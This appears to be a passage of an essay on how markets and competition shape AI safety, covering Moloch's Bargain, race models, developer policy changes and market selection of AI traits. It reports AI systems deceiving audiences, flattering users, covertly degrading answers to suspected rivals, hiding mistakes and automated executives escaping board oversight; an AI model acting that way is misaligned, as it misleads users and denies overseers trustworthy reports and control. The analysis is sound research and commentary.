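How a company charges affects which mistakes it has reason to correct. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee costs the company more the longer they talk, so the company gains from extra conversation only if it makes the subscriber more likely to stay. With usage fees, every extra word brings in money, so a developer could profit from a model that takes longer than it needs to. Competition limits this, because customers compare bills. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in its filing that Claude Opus 5.5 reduced customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. This suggests that the company expects to gain more from cheaper work than from padding.

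Advertising gives a company a more direct interest in holding users' attention. Longer conversations leave more room for advertisements, so a developer may start to use conversation length to judge new versions of its model, and later to train them. The person who asks for advice is also no longer the one who pays for it. If someone asks which mattress to buy, the most honest answer may be one that no advertiser wants to fund. Clear labels on paid recommendations would help, but they would not show whether the model had learned to keep people talking.

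The problem is harder to define for a companion product, which people use for friendship or comfort. Someone who returns every evening may be getting real support or may be losing touch with other people, and the usage record could look the same in both cases. Flattery from a companion may also never cause an obvious failure like the broken program that a flattering coding agent eventually produces. OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance when it released its April update, but had not made that research part of its release process. It later acknowledged that far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier.

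### Training models to win an audience

The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of competition for an audience. El and Zou (2025) tested this effect more directly in *Moloch's Bargain* by training models to win customers, votes and attention. The title refers to an essay in which Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone give up something valuable to keep up.

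The experiment used two small models that anyone can download, one each from the Qwen and Llama families, with about eight billion parameters each. For the sales contest, the models wrote advertisements from descriptions of electronic goods on Amazon. For elections, they wrote campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and for social media, they turned news articles into posts. El and Zou told the models to stay truthful.

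Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies. Each person read two messages, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou trained the writing models in two ways. With rejection fine-tuning, a model learned to imitate the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it. With text feedback, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. Each contest used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and a different 1,024 for testing.

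To measure harm, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare each message with the original facts. People checked 100 of its judgements and mostly agreed, though GPT-4o often missed posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% against the untrained model would mean no gain.

| Contest | Model | Win rate after training | Share of messages with each problem, before and after |
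| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.7% to 7.2%; populist rhetoric: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.1% to 6.4%; populist rhetoric: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.7% to 4.8%; unsafe encouragement: 1.6% to 1.9% |
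| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.8% to 5.5%; unsafe encouragement: 1.0% to 1.4% |

The problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. Some examples were minor but clearly false. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave the toll as at least 78.

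The paper's summary makes the effects sound larger than they were. The 188.6% rise it reports in disinformation on social media is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The 14% rise is about three more misleading advertisements in 1,024. For elections, the summary combines one model's gain in votes with the other model's increase in disinformation and populist rhetoric.

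Success with audiences and dishonesty also didn't always rise together. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen misrepresented products about 50% more often but gained almost no sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. Populist rhetoric isn't necessarily dishonest, as El and Zou partly acknowledge, so an increase in it is less clearly harmful than an invented death toll.

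When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple facts such as age, education and income, the gains in popularity were similar or larger. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Training for popularity therefore made advertisements less accurate and campaign statements more populist with both audiences, while its effect on other harms depended on the audience.

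A simulated audience can't find out that the watch case isn't silicone. El and Zou also asked real people to compare Llama's advertisements, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This confirms that the training made the model more persuasive to people. It does not show that the false claims persuaded these people, or that they would have bought from the same seller again. Fine-tuning itself could also have caused some of the new errors, regardless of what the audience preferred. A comparison model trained on randomly chosen messages would have helped to separate the two causes.

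Related experiments partly support their finding. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models trained only to get the most from a negotiation became more deceptive, although nothing in their score rewarded deception. They kept their language bland and made offers that would leave the other side worse off than no deal. When both negotiators had this training, the outcome was bad for both. However, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports no clear change in lying after 50 steps of reinforcement learning that favoured the business, which may have been too few. In another part of the study, training that favoured honesty did reduce how often the model lied.

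More deception also isn't always more profitable. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), the better-performing models without step-by-step reasoning won 80% of their bidding contests when the rules didn't mention deception and 66% when the rules allowed it, although they deceived much more in the second case. *PieArena* (2026) compares 3,270 negotiations and finds that agents that lied more than their opponents captured slightly more of the value, about two percentage points for a typical difference in lying. Agents with better reputations captured about two points less for a typical difference in reputation, so a good reputation brought no advantage within a single deal.

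### When customers can reward honesty

Markets can also push developers the other way, towards honesty and reliability. Businesses want software that works, advice they can rely on and agents that don't destroy their data. A developer that supplies these can charge more or keep its customers for longer. If honesty and reliability sell, developers have a commercial reason to train for them, which a developer with no customers would lack.

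This argument depends on repeat business. Suppose a seller can gain $6 by misleading a customer who would otherwise bring in $1,000 of profit over the coming years. If the customer would leave on discovering the deception, misleading them is profitable only when the chance of discovery is below 0.6%. Misleading a customer who will never return is profitable whatever the chance of discovery, unless the law or public criticism adds a cost. Large companies that use the same model every day are much more like the returning customer, and they supply most of Anthropic's revenue.

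A serious objection to the idea that markets simply reward deception is that the experiments finding deception mostly leave out what happens after the sale. El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which might reduce the harm. OpenAI also withdrew its flattering model within days, though presumably not only to avoid losing customers.

How well the market rewards a good trait depends on when a buyer can detect it:

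- **Before buying:** A customer can compare prices and speed, and can try a coding agent on a few real problems.
- **After using the product:** An invented legal citation comes to light when a lawyer looks it up, and an unreliable agent reveals itself over months of work. A developer's record matters most here.
- **Hardly ever:** A patient may not know whether a different answer would have led to better treatment. A business may not find a security flaw in its new software until an attacker does, and may never learn which model wrote it.

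Flattery is a particularly difficult problem because users see it and may mistake it for quality. When people judge honesty by how honest an answer sounds, a developer can gain as much from a convincing tone as from better advice. Ordinary customers also cannot see how a model is likely to behave when nobody is checking it, because they have only seen its behaviour under observation.

Outside testing can reveal some of these traits. A large business can hire experts to attack a model before buying it, and an independent tester can publish results for everyone else. Warranties and legal liability make the seller pay for faults that buyers couldn't have detected. American law, for example, prohibits deceptive sales practices whether or not customers notice them. Buyers may also begin to shop through AI agents that check every claim in an advertisement, which few people have time to do. But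 a seller could train its own model against a copy of the buying agent and keep whatever passes the agent's checks.

Better information doesn't help when the customer likes the result and the harm falls on someone else. A political campaign that buys false but effective messages gets what it paid for. OpenAI's service blocked El and Zou from fine-tuning a model on election material, although it had no comparable restriction on sales or social media. A company can therefore turn down harmful business, at least where it expects the harm to attract attention.

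The developer also has to know what its model does. A company that compares the profit from deception with the loss of trust can decide against it, but OpenAI never made such a decision about flattery because it had no release test for it. Training can produce a profitable form of deception before anyone at the company notices, and the models that customers prefer may then spread without anyone choosing the trait.

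When AI is used to improve AI, the most important user of a model may be its own developer. The developer has good reason to want research agents that report failed experiments honestly, because it pays for the computing time they waste and builds on their results. It can also watch them more closely than any customer could. But its staff, like other buyers, struggle to spot faults that look like good work. If an agent's subtle error makes a new model score higher, the developer may not discover the error from its own results, and no outside customer is in a position to report it.

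## Does competition make developers hurry and cut safety?

A developer that takes the time to find hidden faults in a new model may let a rival finish first. Economists and philosophers study this tradeoff with race models, simplified games where each player weighs its own speed against a danger to everyone.

### The original race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

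A team that builds a successful AI gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If another team succeeds, each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then wins with probability 1 ÷ *n*, so giving up a little safety costs a team that amount divided by *n*. It also raises the team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level. The gain and the cost balance when

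*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1.

The maximum µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, teams usually differ so much in skill that giving up safety rarely changes who wins. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2, calculated from the formulas.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
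| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams both make the race more dangerous here, but extra teams can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When µ, which sets how much capability matters, is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

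The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team knows every capability, the leader's safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety is 0.6. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. Letting the leader win has the same expected payoff, since 0.6 × 0.5 is also 0.3. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2, so two excellent teams take enormous risks when they discover that their capabilities are nearly equal.

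That result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects the outcome. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead makes victory very likely. Otherwise, public knowledge tends to make the race safer, because states that find they are far apart in capability compete less.

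Misjudging a rival can also do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, which hurried partly because nobody knew how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

### A two-firm example

A smaller game with invented numbers shows the incentives more clearly. Two firms compete for a prize of 100, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. A careful winner has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a hasty winner a 30% chance. Firms that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a hasty firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The table gives one firm's expected payoff.

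| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm is careful** | 45 | 18 |
| **Firm hurries** | 56 | 35 |

The 56, for instance, is the prize multiplied by an 80% chance of winning and a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. Each firm earns more by hurrying, whatever its rival does. So both hurry and get 35, although they would have got 45 each by being careful, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to 30%. Economists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

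Now suppose that a hasty winner causes a disaster half the time. A firm that hurries against a careful rival then gets only 40, so when both are careful, neither gains by hurrying. But if both are hurrying, each gets 25 and would get only 18 by becoming careful alone. Both situations are stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. In this version, a firm should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least 58% likely to be careful too.

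With the other numbers unchanged, hurrying is always better when the hasty risk is below about 44%, and care is always better above 64%. Between those values, both outcomes are stable. The dispute over whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma is therefore partly about how dangerous haste is. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level ability, is in a competitor's own interest. Its reasons include the risks of racing itself and the likelihood that racing provokes opponents to race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, makes a similar objection.

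The objection is weaker if developers disagree about the danger. A firm that puts the risk from hurrying at 30% will hurry whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the risk at 50% should then hurry too, because it expects a payoff of 25 from hurrying and only 18 from being careful. One optimistic firm is therefore enough to start a race, even if all the others would have preferred to be careful.

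Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find the same division in a model where two firms choose when to stop advancing and a disaster would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each wants to stop only if the other stops too.

If firms see immediately when a rival stops, they stop by a definite point, because the last one still advancing has no reason to go further, but if they find out slowly, they may race until disaster. In another version, each firm suspects that its rival is the kind that never stops, and if the suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster.

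Information benefits the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model and mostly harms the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the two models concern different information. A developer that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, while one that knows its rival has stopped has a reason to stop too. Frontier developers can already see from public benchmarks roughly how close their rivals are, but they can learn much less from them about whether a rival has slowed its internal research.

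### How much of the hurry comes from rivalry?

Investors' money can make a race to build AGI safer or more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. If there are few firms, it can also reduce the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, because each firm can do more safety work. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make catastrophe more likely.

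Above that number, firms also race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, similarly concludes that the prospect of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter racing unless the loss falls on the developer that causes it. This could explain why a company builds a technology it warns about, though other motives could too.

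In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan tries to calculate how much rivalry matters. Gan considers three laboratories during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the calculation, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If one rule held them all to the pace that was best for them as a group, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The slower pace is safer mainly because safety research has more time to accumulate before the most dangerous models exist.

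Gan then asks why the laboratories don't slow down voluntarily. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for the harm to other laboratories would, by themselves, make a laboratory refuse the delay only if it lowered the hazard by less than 0.0075. In the model, the prize for arriving early accounts for the difference between the two figures.

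The precise figures make this evidence look stronger than it is. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would put half their compute into research. Gan therefore assumed that developers race and calculated how much the prize would have to matter to them. The contest explains about 65% of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, but only about 44% if that chance is 25%. If the whole period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes the model fit.

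Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a single laboratory adopts the safer pace, its rivals slow down only partway, so the industry gets much less than the full reduction in risk. They also find that one firm's credible commitment to caution can slow the others. Restraint by one developer may therefore do some good, provided its rivals believe it will last.

### When discoveries spread between rivals

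Rivals also learn from one another, which can speed up the industry even if no single company's self-improvement loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares three simulated research networks. In the first, closed laboratories have strong internal loops but share little. In the second, members of an open network share many of their discoveries, though their own loops are weaker. In the third, blocs compete globally, working harder and sharing unevenly. The model treats AGI and superintelligence as fixed levels of capability.

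| Network | Research effort, relative to a reference of 1 | Years until the first AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open network | 0.8 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 | 4.4 |

The open network moves fastest from AGI to superintelligence, despite making the least effort, because its members build on each other's discoveries. The global competition reaches AGI soonest because Burtsev assumed competition raises effort by a fifth.

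The simulated dates mean little, because Burtsev chose a baseline in which AGI would arrive in 2050 without any help from AI, and describes the other settings as illustrative. The simulation also doesn't model developers' choices about safety, so it can show how competition might leave less time for precautions, but not whether developers would take fewer of them.

Gan concludes instead that if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, so all would slow to the pace they would have agreed on. Burtsev's model fixes each laboratory's effort in advance, while Gan's lets laboratories reduce it when they can no longer win. Real developers are somewhere between secrecy and full openness, since leaks and distillation pass on some of their secrets. This partial sharing could speed up the industry without removing the reward for being first.

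### Races between human players

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people, rather than models, behave in a race. It paired online participants as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of ending it. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

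Unsafe choices also raised the winner's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

The experiment did not confirm the researchers' predictions. Many participants chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90%, about as often as when it was 60%. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

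The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that participants tended to copy their rivals. When the players were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, the odds of the participant choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who chose Unsafe in the first round were also more likely to choose it later.

The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns need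 testing in a new experiment before anyone relies on them.

The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group working alone. Setbacks hurt only the player who suffered them, whereas the race models are mostly about harm to everyone. The copying is the result that carries over best to companies, and it means that one developer's shortcut could spread to developers that would not have been the first to take it.

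In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. The models differed greatly in how they responded to risk and to their rivals. In games with three to five players, the effect of adding competitors varied. Some models could state the rules but failed to keep track of the race, and rewording the same game could change their choices. These simulations are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about real executives.

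### What developers have done

Anthropic is the best-documented case of a developer changing its safety policy because of rivals. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, divided models into safety levels and required precautions for each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures.

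Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, the new policy commits Anthropic to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only under narrower conditions. The board approved the policy unanimously. In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

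Kaplan reasons like the careful firm in the two-firm game, which gets 18 if it stays careful while its rival hurries and 35 if it hurries too. Anthropic adds its usual argument that careful developers shouldn't leave the frontier to others.

The old promise was also less firm than many people thought. The first version already allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change written in a personal capacity, acknowledges that it had been easy to get the impression that the company had left itself no way to back out.

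*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, reports that version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced some numerical limits with more qualitative ones in October 2024, and that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The score fell to 1.7 a year later. The essay also reports that GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, largely accepted Anthropic's argument and found that version 3.0 had not lowered any existing protection.

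The rewrite is therefore strong evidence that competition can weaken a promise to stop, but much weaker evidence that it made any particular model less safe. The rewrite may still affect other companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that policies of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models. The revision allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly.

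Such clauses resemble the copying in the experiment. A developer that matches its rivals will stay careful as long as they do, and need not lose a race to a careless one. But if every leading developer adjusts to the others, the least careful can lower the standard for all. OpenAI has promised to announce its adjustments, which would at least make this visible.

Testing time is a more direct measure of haste. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers got to check its latest models from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 had six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That could be true, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight, but people still need time to investigate odd results, such as the expert testers' doubts about the flattering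 version of GPT-4o.

### When a developer held back

Anthropic is also the clearest example of restraint. In April 2026 it judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and gave it only to selected organizations, so they could secure their software. By June, about 200 vetted organizations in more than fifteen countries had access, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with filters that sent risky requests about biology or cybersecurity to an older, weaker model.

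The restriction gave those organizations roughly two months to find and fix flaws before anyone could buy a similar model. The restriction also fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is large. Epoch AI estimated in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. A developer whose rivals already sold an equally capable model would have lost more customers and protected fewer people by waiting.

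*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the market rewards visible restraint. Customers and investors noticed the restricted release of Mythos and Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, but nobody seemed to care about the falling SaferAI score. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between February and late May, but its revenue was also growing extremely fast, so the rise is poor evidence that investors were paying for caution. The distinction between visible and invisible restraint is still useful, because outsiders may never learn that a company has delayed a training run.

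Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers, without telling the user, when that user appeared to be developing a rival's frontier system. Researchers found this restriction in the documents published with the model. About a day later, Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible, but kept it. The company may have wanted to protect its lead or to slow developers it trusted less. Either way, rivalry had led a company that promotes honest AI to build a model that misled some paying customers.

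### Who pays for an accident?

Many accidents hurt the firm that causes them more than anyone else, because it loses customers. That gives it a selfish reason to be careful. A comment on *AI arms race*, a discussion of the race model, adds that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. For example, an agent that ignores its instructions is both dangerous and a bad product. When safety and performance improve together, a developer cannot get ahead by giving up safety.

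In the two-firm game, a large enough penalty on the firm that causes a disaster gives both firms reason to be careful. In the version where a hasty winner has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, a penalty of about 58 is enough to make mutual care stable. Above about 131, each firm does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

Now suppose that a disaster causes both firms the same extra loss, no matter who caused it. If both are being careful, neither gains by hurrying once that loss reaches about 69. But the loss must exceed about 425 before care is the better choice whatever the rival does. A firm facing a hasty rival can lower the chance of disaster only from 30% to 26% by being careful, so even a large shared loss gives it little reason to change.

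Ordinary accidents are mostly like the penalty, in that the market can punish a developer for them, while catastrophes are more like the shared loss. A company can lose no more than it is worth, so a disaster that does damage worth ten times the company's value costs it no more than one that just bankrupts it. Liability law and insurance can move some of the cost back to the developer, but neither can make a company pay for harm that nobody traces to its model.

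### A developer without rivals

A developer without rivals can still take too much risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that merging firms can improve the outcome in some circumstances. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a monopolist keeps advancing as long as its profit grows proportionally faster than the danger. If another month of development would raise its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, it would continue, even if the disaster would kill people who had no share in those profits.

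Race models also mostly leave out what the winner does with its power. RAND, an American research organization, describes how an early lead in AGI could become permanent if a developer or country kept reinvesting what its AI earned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) treats races and the concentration of power as separate dangers, and reducing one can increase the other.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks over the next five years. The experts considered both competitive dynamics and the centralization of power to be among the five most severe. They gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, if organizations carried on as before. With practical safeguards in place, their estimate fell to 10% or less for competition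 but stayed above 10% for centralized power. These estimates are opinions rather than measured frequencies, but they suggest that the experts thought competition would be easier to make safe than centralized power.

A developer with no competitors could take longer to test its models and could not blame competition for any shortcuts it took. But it would also have less to fear from its mistakes, because customers who disliked how its models behaved could not switch to another developer.

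## Could market selection favour goals that nobody chose?

When customers switch developers, they help decide which AI systems spread. A system that wins customers runs in more copies, earns more money to develop its successors and is imitated by rivals, while one that loses customers soon disappears. Through this market selection, any tendency that helps the systems that have it could spread across the whole industry, even if no developer intended it and no customer asked for it.

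A small advantage can make a trait common if it lasts. Suppose that 1% of AI agents have some trait, and that the ratio of agents with the trait to agents without it grows by 10% each generation. After about 48 generations, half of all agents have the trait. The calculation is the same for a trait that customers value, such as accuracy, and for one they would reject if they noticed it, such as skill at hiding mistakes.

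### Selection without intention

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development is likely to meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. A developer that trains a new model from scratch still reuses designs, data and training environments that worked before, and its rivals copy what they can, so later models can resemble earlier ones without being exact copies.

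In this argument, "selfish" describes behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. The lancet liver fluke, for example, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal eats it and becomes the fluke's next host. The fluke has no plan, but flukes that affected ants this way reached new hosts more often.

Hendrycks expects competition to weaken developers' influence over AI systems until selection shapes those systems more than deliberate choice does, and expects selection to favour selfish systems. Suppose one company tells its marketing agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal, so it should perform better. Similarly, an agent that handles a company's payroll, orders and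 customer records is harder to remove than a standalone one, so it stays in use even if nobody designed it to resist removal.

The example of the law-breaking agent leaves out who pays the fine. A company that is liable for its agent's actions may pay extra for one that won't break the law. The point about removal is more convincing because it already applies to old software that a company can't afford to replace.

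Hendrycks supports the claim that competition erodes safety by pointing to the change from programs like Deep Blue, the chess computer whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks that even their makers don't fully understand. This change shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but not that they have been selecting for selfishness. Hendrycks also doesn't calculate whether market prices could hold selfishness back.

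### Machines that make machines

The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes made that calculation in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They model an economy in which firms use machines and a fixed supply of electricity to produce output. Software in each machine divides the output between new machines and consumer goods. A machine of type *h* puts its first *h* units of output into new machines and the rest into consumer goods, and it copies its software onto every machine it makes. The firm controls only how much electricity the machine gets.

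People get the most goods when each machine makes exactly one replacement, so the best value of *h* is 1. If a machine produces 1.5 units in total, that leaves half a unit for consumers. Suppose a copying error creates some machines of type 1.01, which each make 1.01 machines and 0.49 units of consumer goods. If machines and goods sell for the same price, the firm's revenue is unchanged, so it has no reason to object. Whether these machines spread depends on what buyers can see.

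If buyers understand the software perfectly, they can refuse to pay for machines that copy themselves too much. Firms then earn nothing from the extra copies, so they supply less electricity, which stops the faulty type from spreading. Transparency doesn't guarantee this, because the faulty type would still spread if buyers could identify it but the market priced all machines equally.

If buyers can't tell machines apart, every type gets the same price and the same electricity, and the types that copy themselves most come to dominate. The only stable outcome is an economy in which machines produce nothing but machines and people consume nothing. Machines and electricity then cost nothing, so no firm loses money by keeping the machines running.

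Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case between these extremes. Buyers see roughly how many machines the seller's machine made, with an error of at most *a* in either direction. A normal machine makes one, so any reading up to 1 + *a* could come from a normal machine. Even if the market destroys every machine with a higher reading, a type that makes slightly too many copies displaces the normal one if

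*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*) > 1,

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is no larger than *x*. The left side is the number of copies a machine makes, multiplied by the chance that they pass inspection.

For example, suppose the largest possible error is 0.1 and larger errors are steadily less likely. A machine that makes 5% too many copies fails inspection 12.5% of the time, so its type dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many fails only 0.5% of the time, so its type grows by about 0.5% per generation. Better monitoring reduces the size of the distortion that can spread, but Ely and Szentes prove that, in their model, an economy without consumer goods is the only stable outcome unless transparency is perfect.

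That proof requires errors close to the maximum to be very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine that made 1% too many copies would fail 5% of the time, and the condition for displacement would not hold. In the model, people can unplug machines but not rewrite their software, whereas AI developers can retrain a system when they find a fault. The model also shows which outcomes are stable, but not how long the economy would take to reach them. With an advantage of 0.5% per generation, a type that began as one machine in a thousand would need about 1,400 generations to become as common as the normal type.

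The model is therefore poor evidence that people will end up with nothing, but it shows how a market of profit-seeking firms could fail to correct a small distortion in what AI systems produce. Ely and Szentes cite the use of AI to train AI as a present-day example of machines making machines. In that case, the distortion might be that a research agent spends slightly more computing time than necessary on its own successors, which its developer could easily mistake for thoroughness.

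### When no single system is at fault

In Ely and Szentes' model, a software error starts the process. In 2021, Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a scenario that doesn't need such an error. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, humanity dies out, but no single person or AI system is the cause.

Companies in Critch's scenario gradually automate their management. The most automated ones negotiate and deliver faster, so they increasingly trade with each other, in materials, construction, property and utilities. Together they become a "production web" that can run without outside input. At first each board meets regularly with its company's automated chief executive to correct the executive's decisions. These meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer and eventually none. Every board might wish the others would keep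 their meetings, but they have no agreement that would let them all slow down. In time the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch calls this kind of process "agent-agnostic" because replacing any one participant would hardly change the result. For example, a more scrupulous chief executive would lose business to competitors. The logic is the same as in the race models, but it applies to companies' everyday decisions as well as to the development of new AI.

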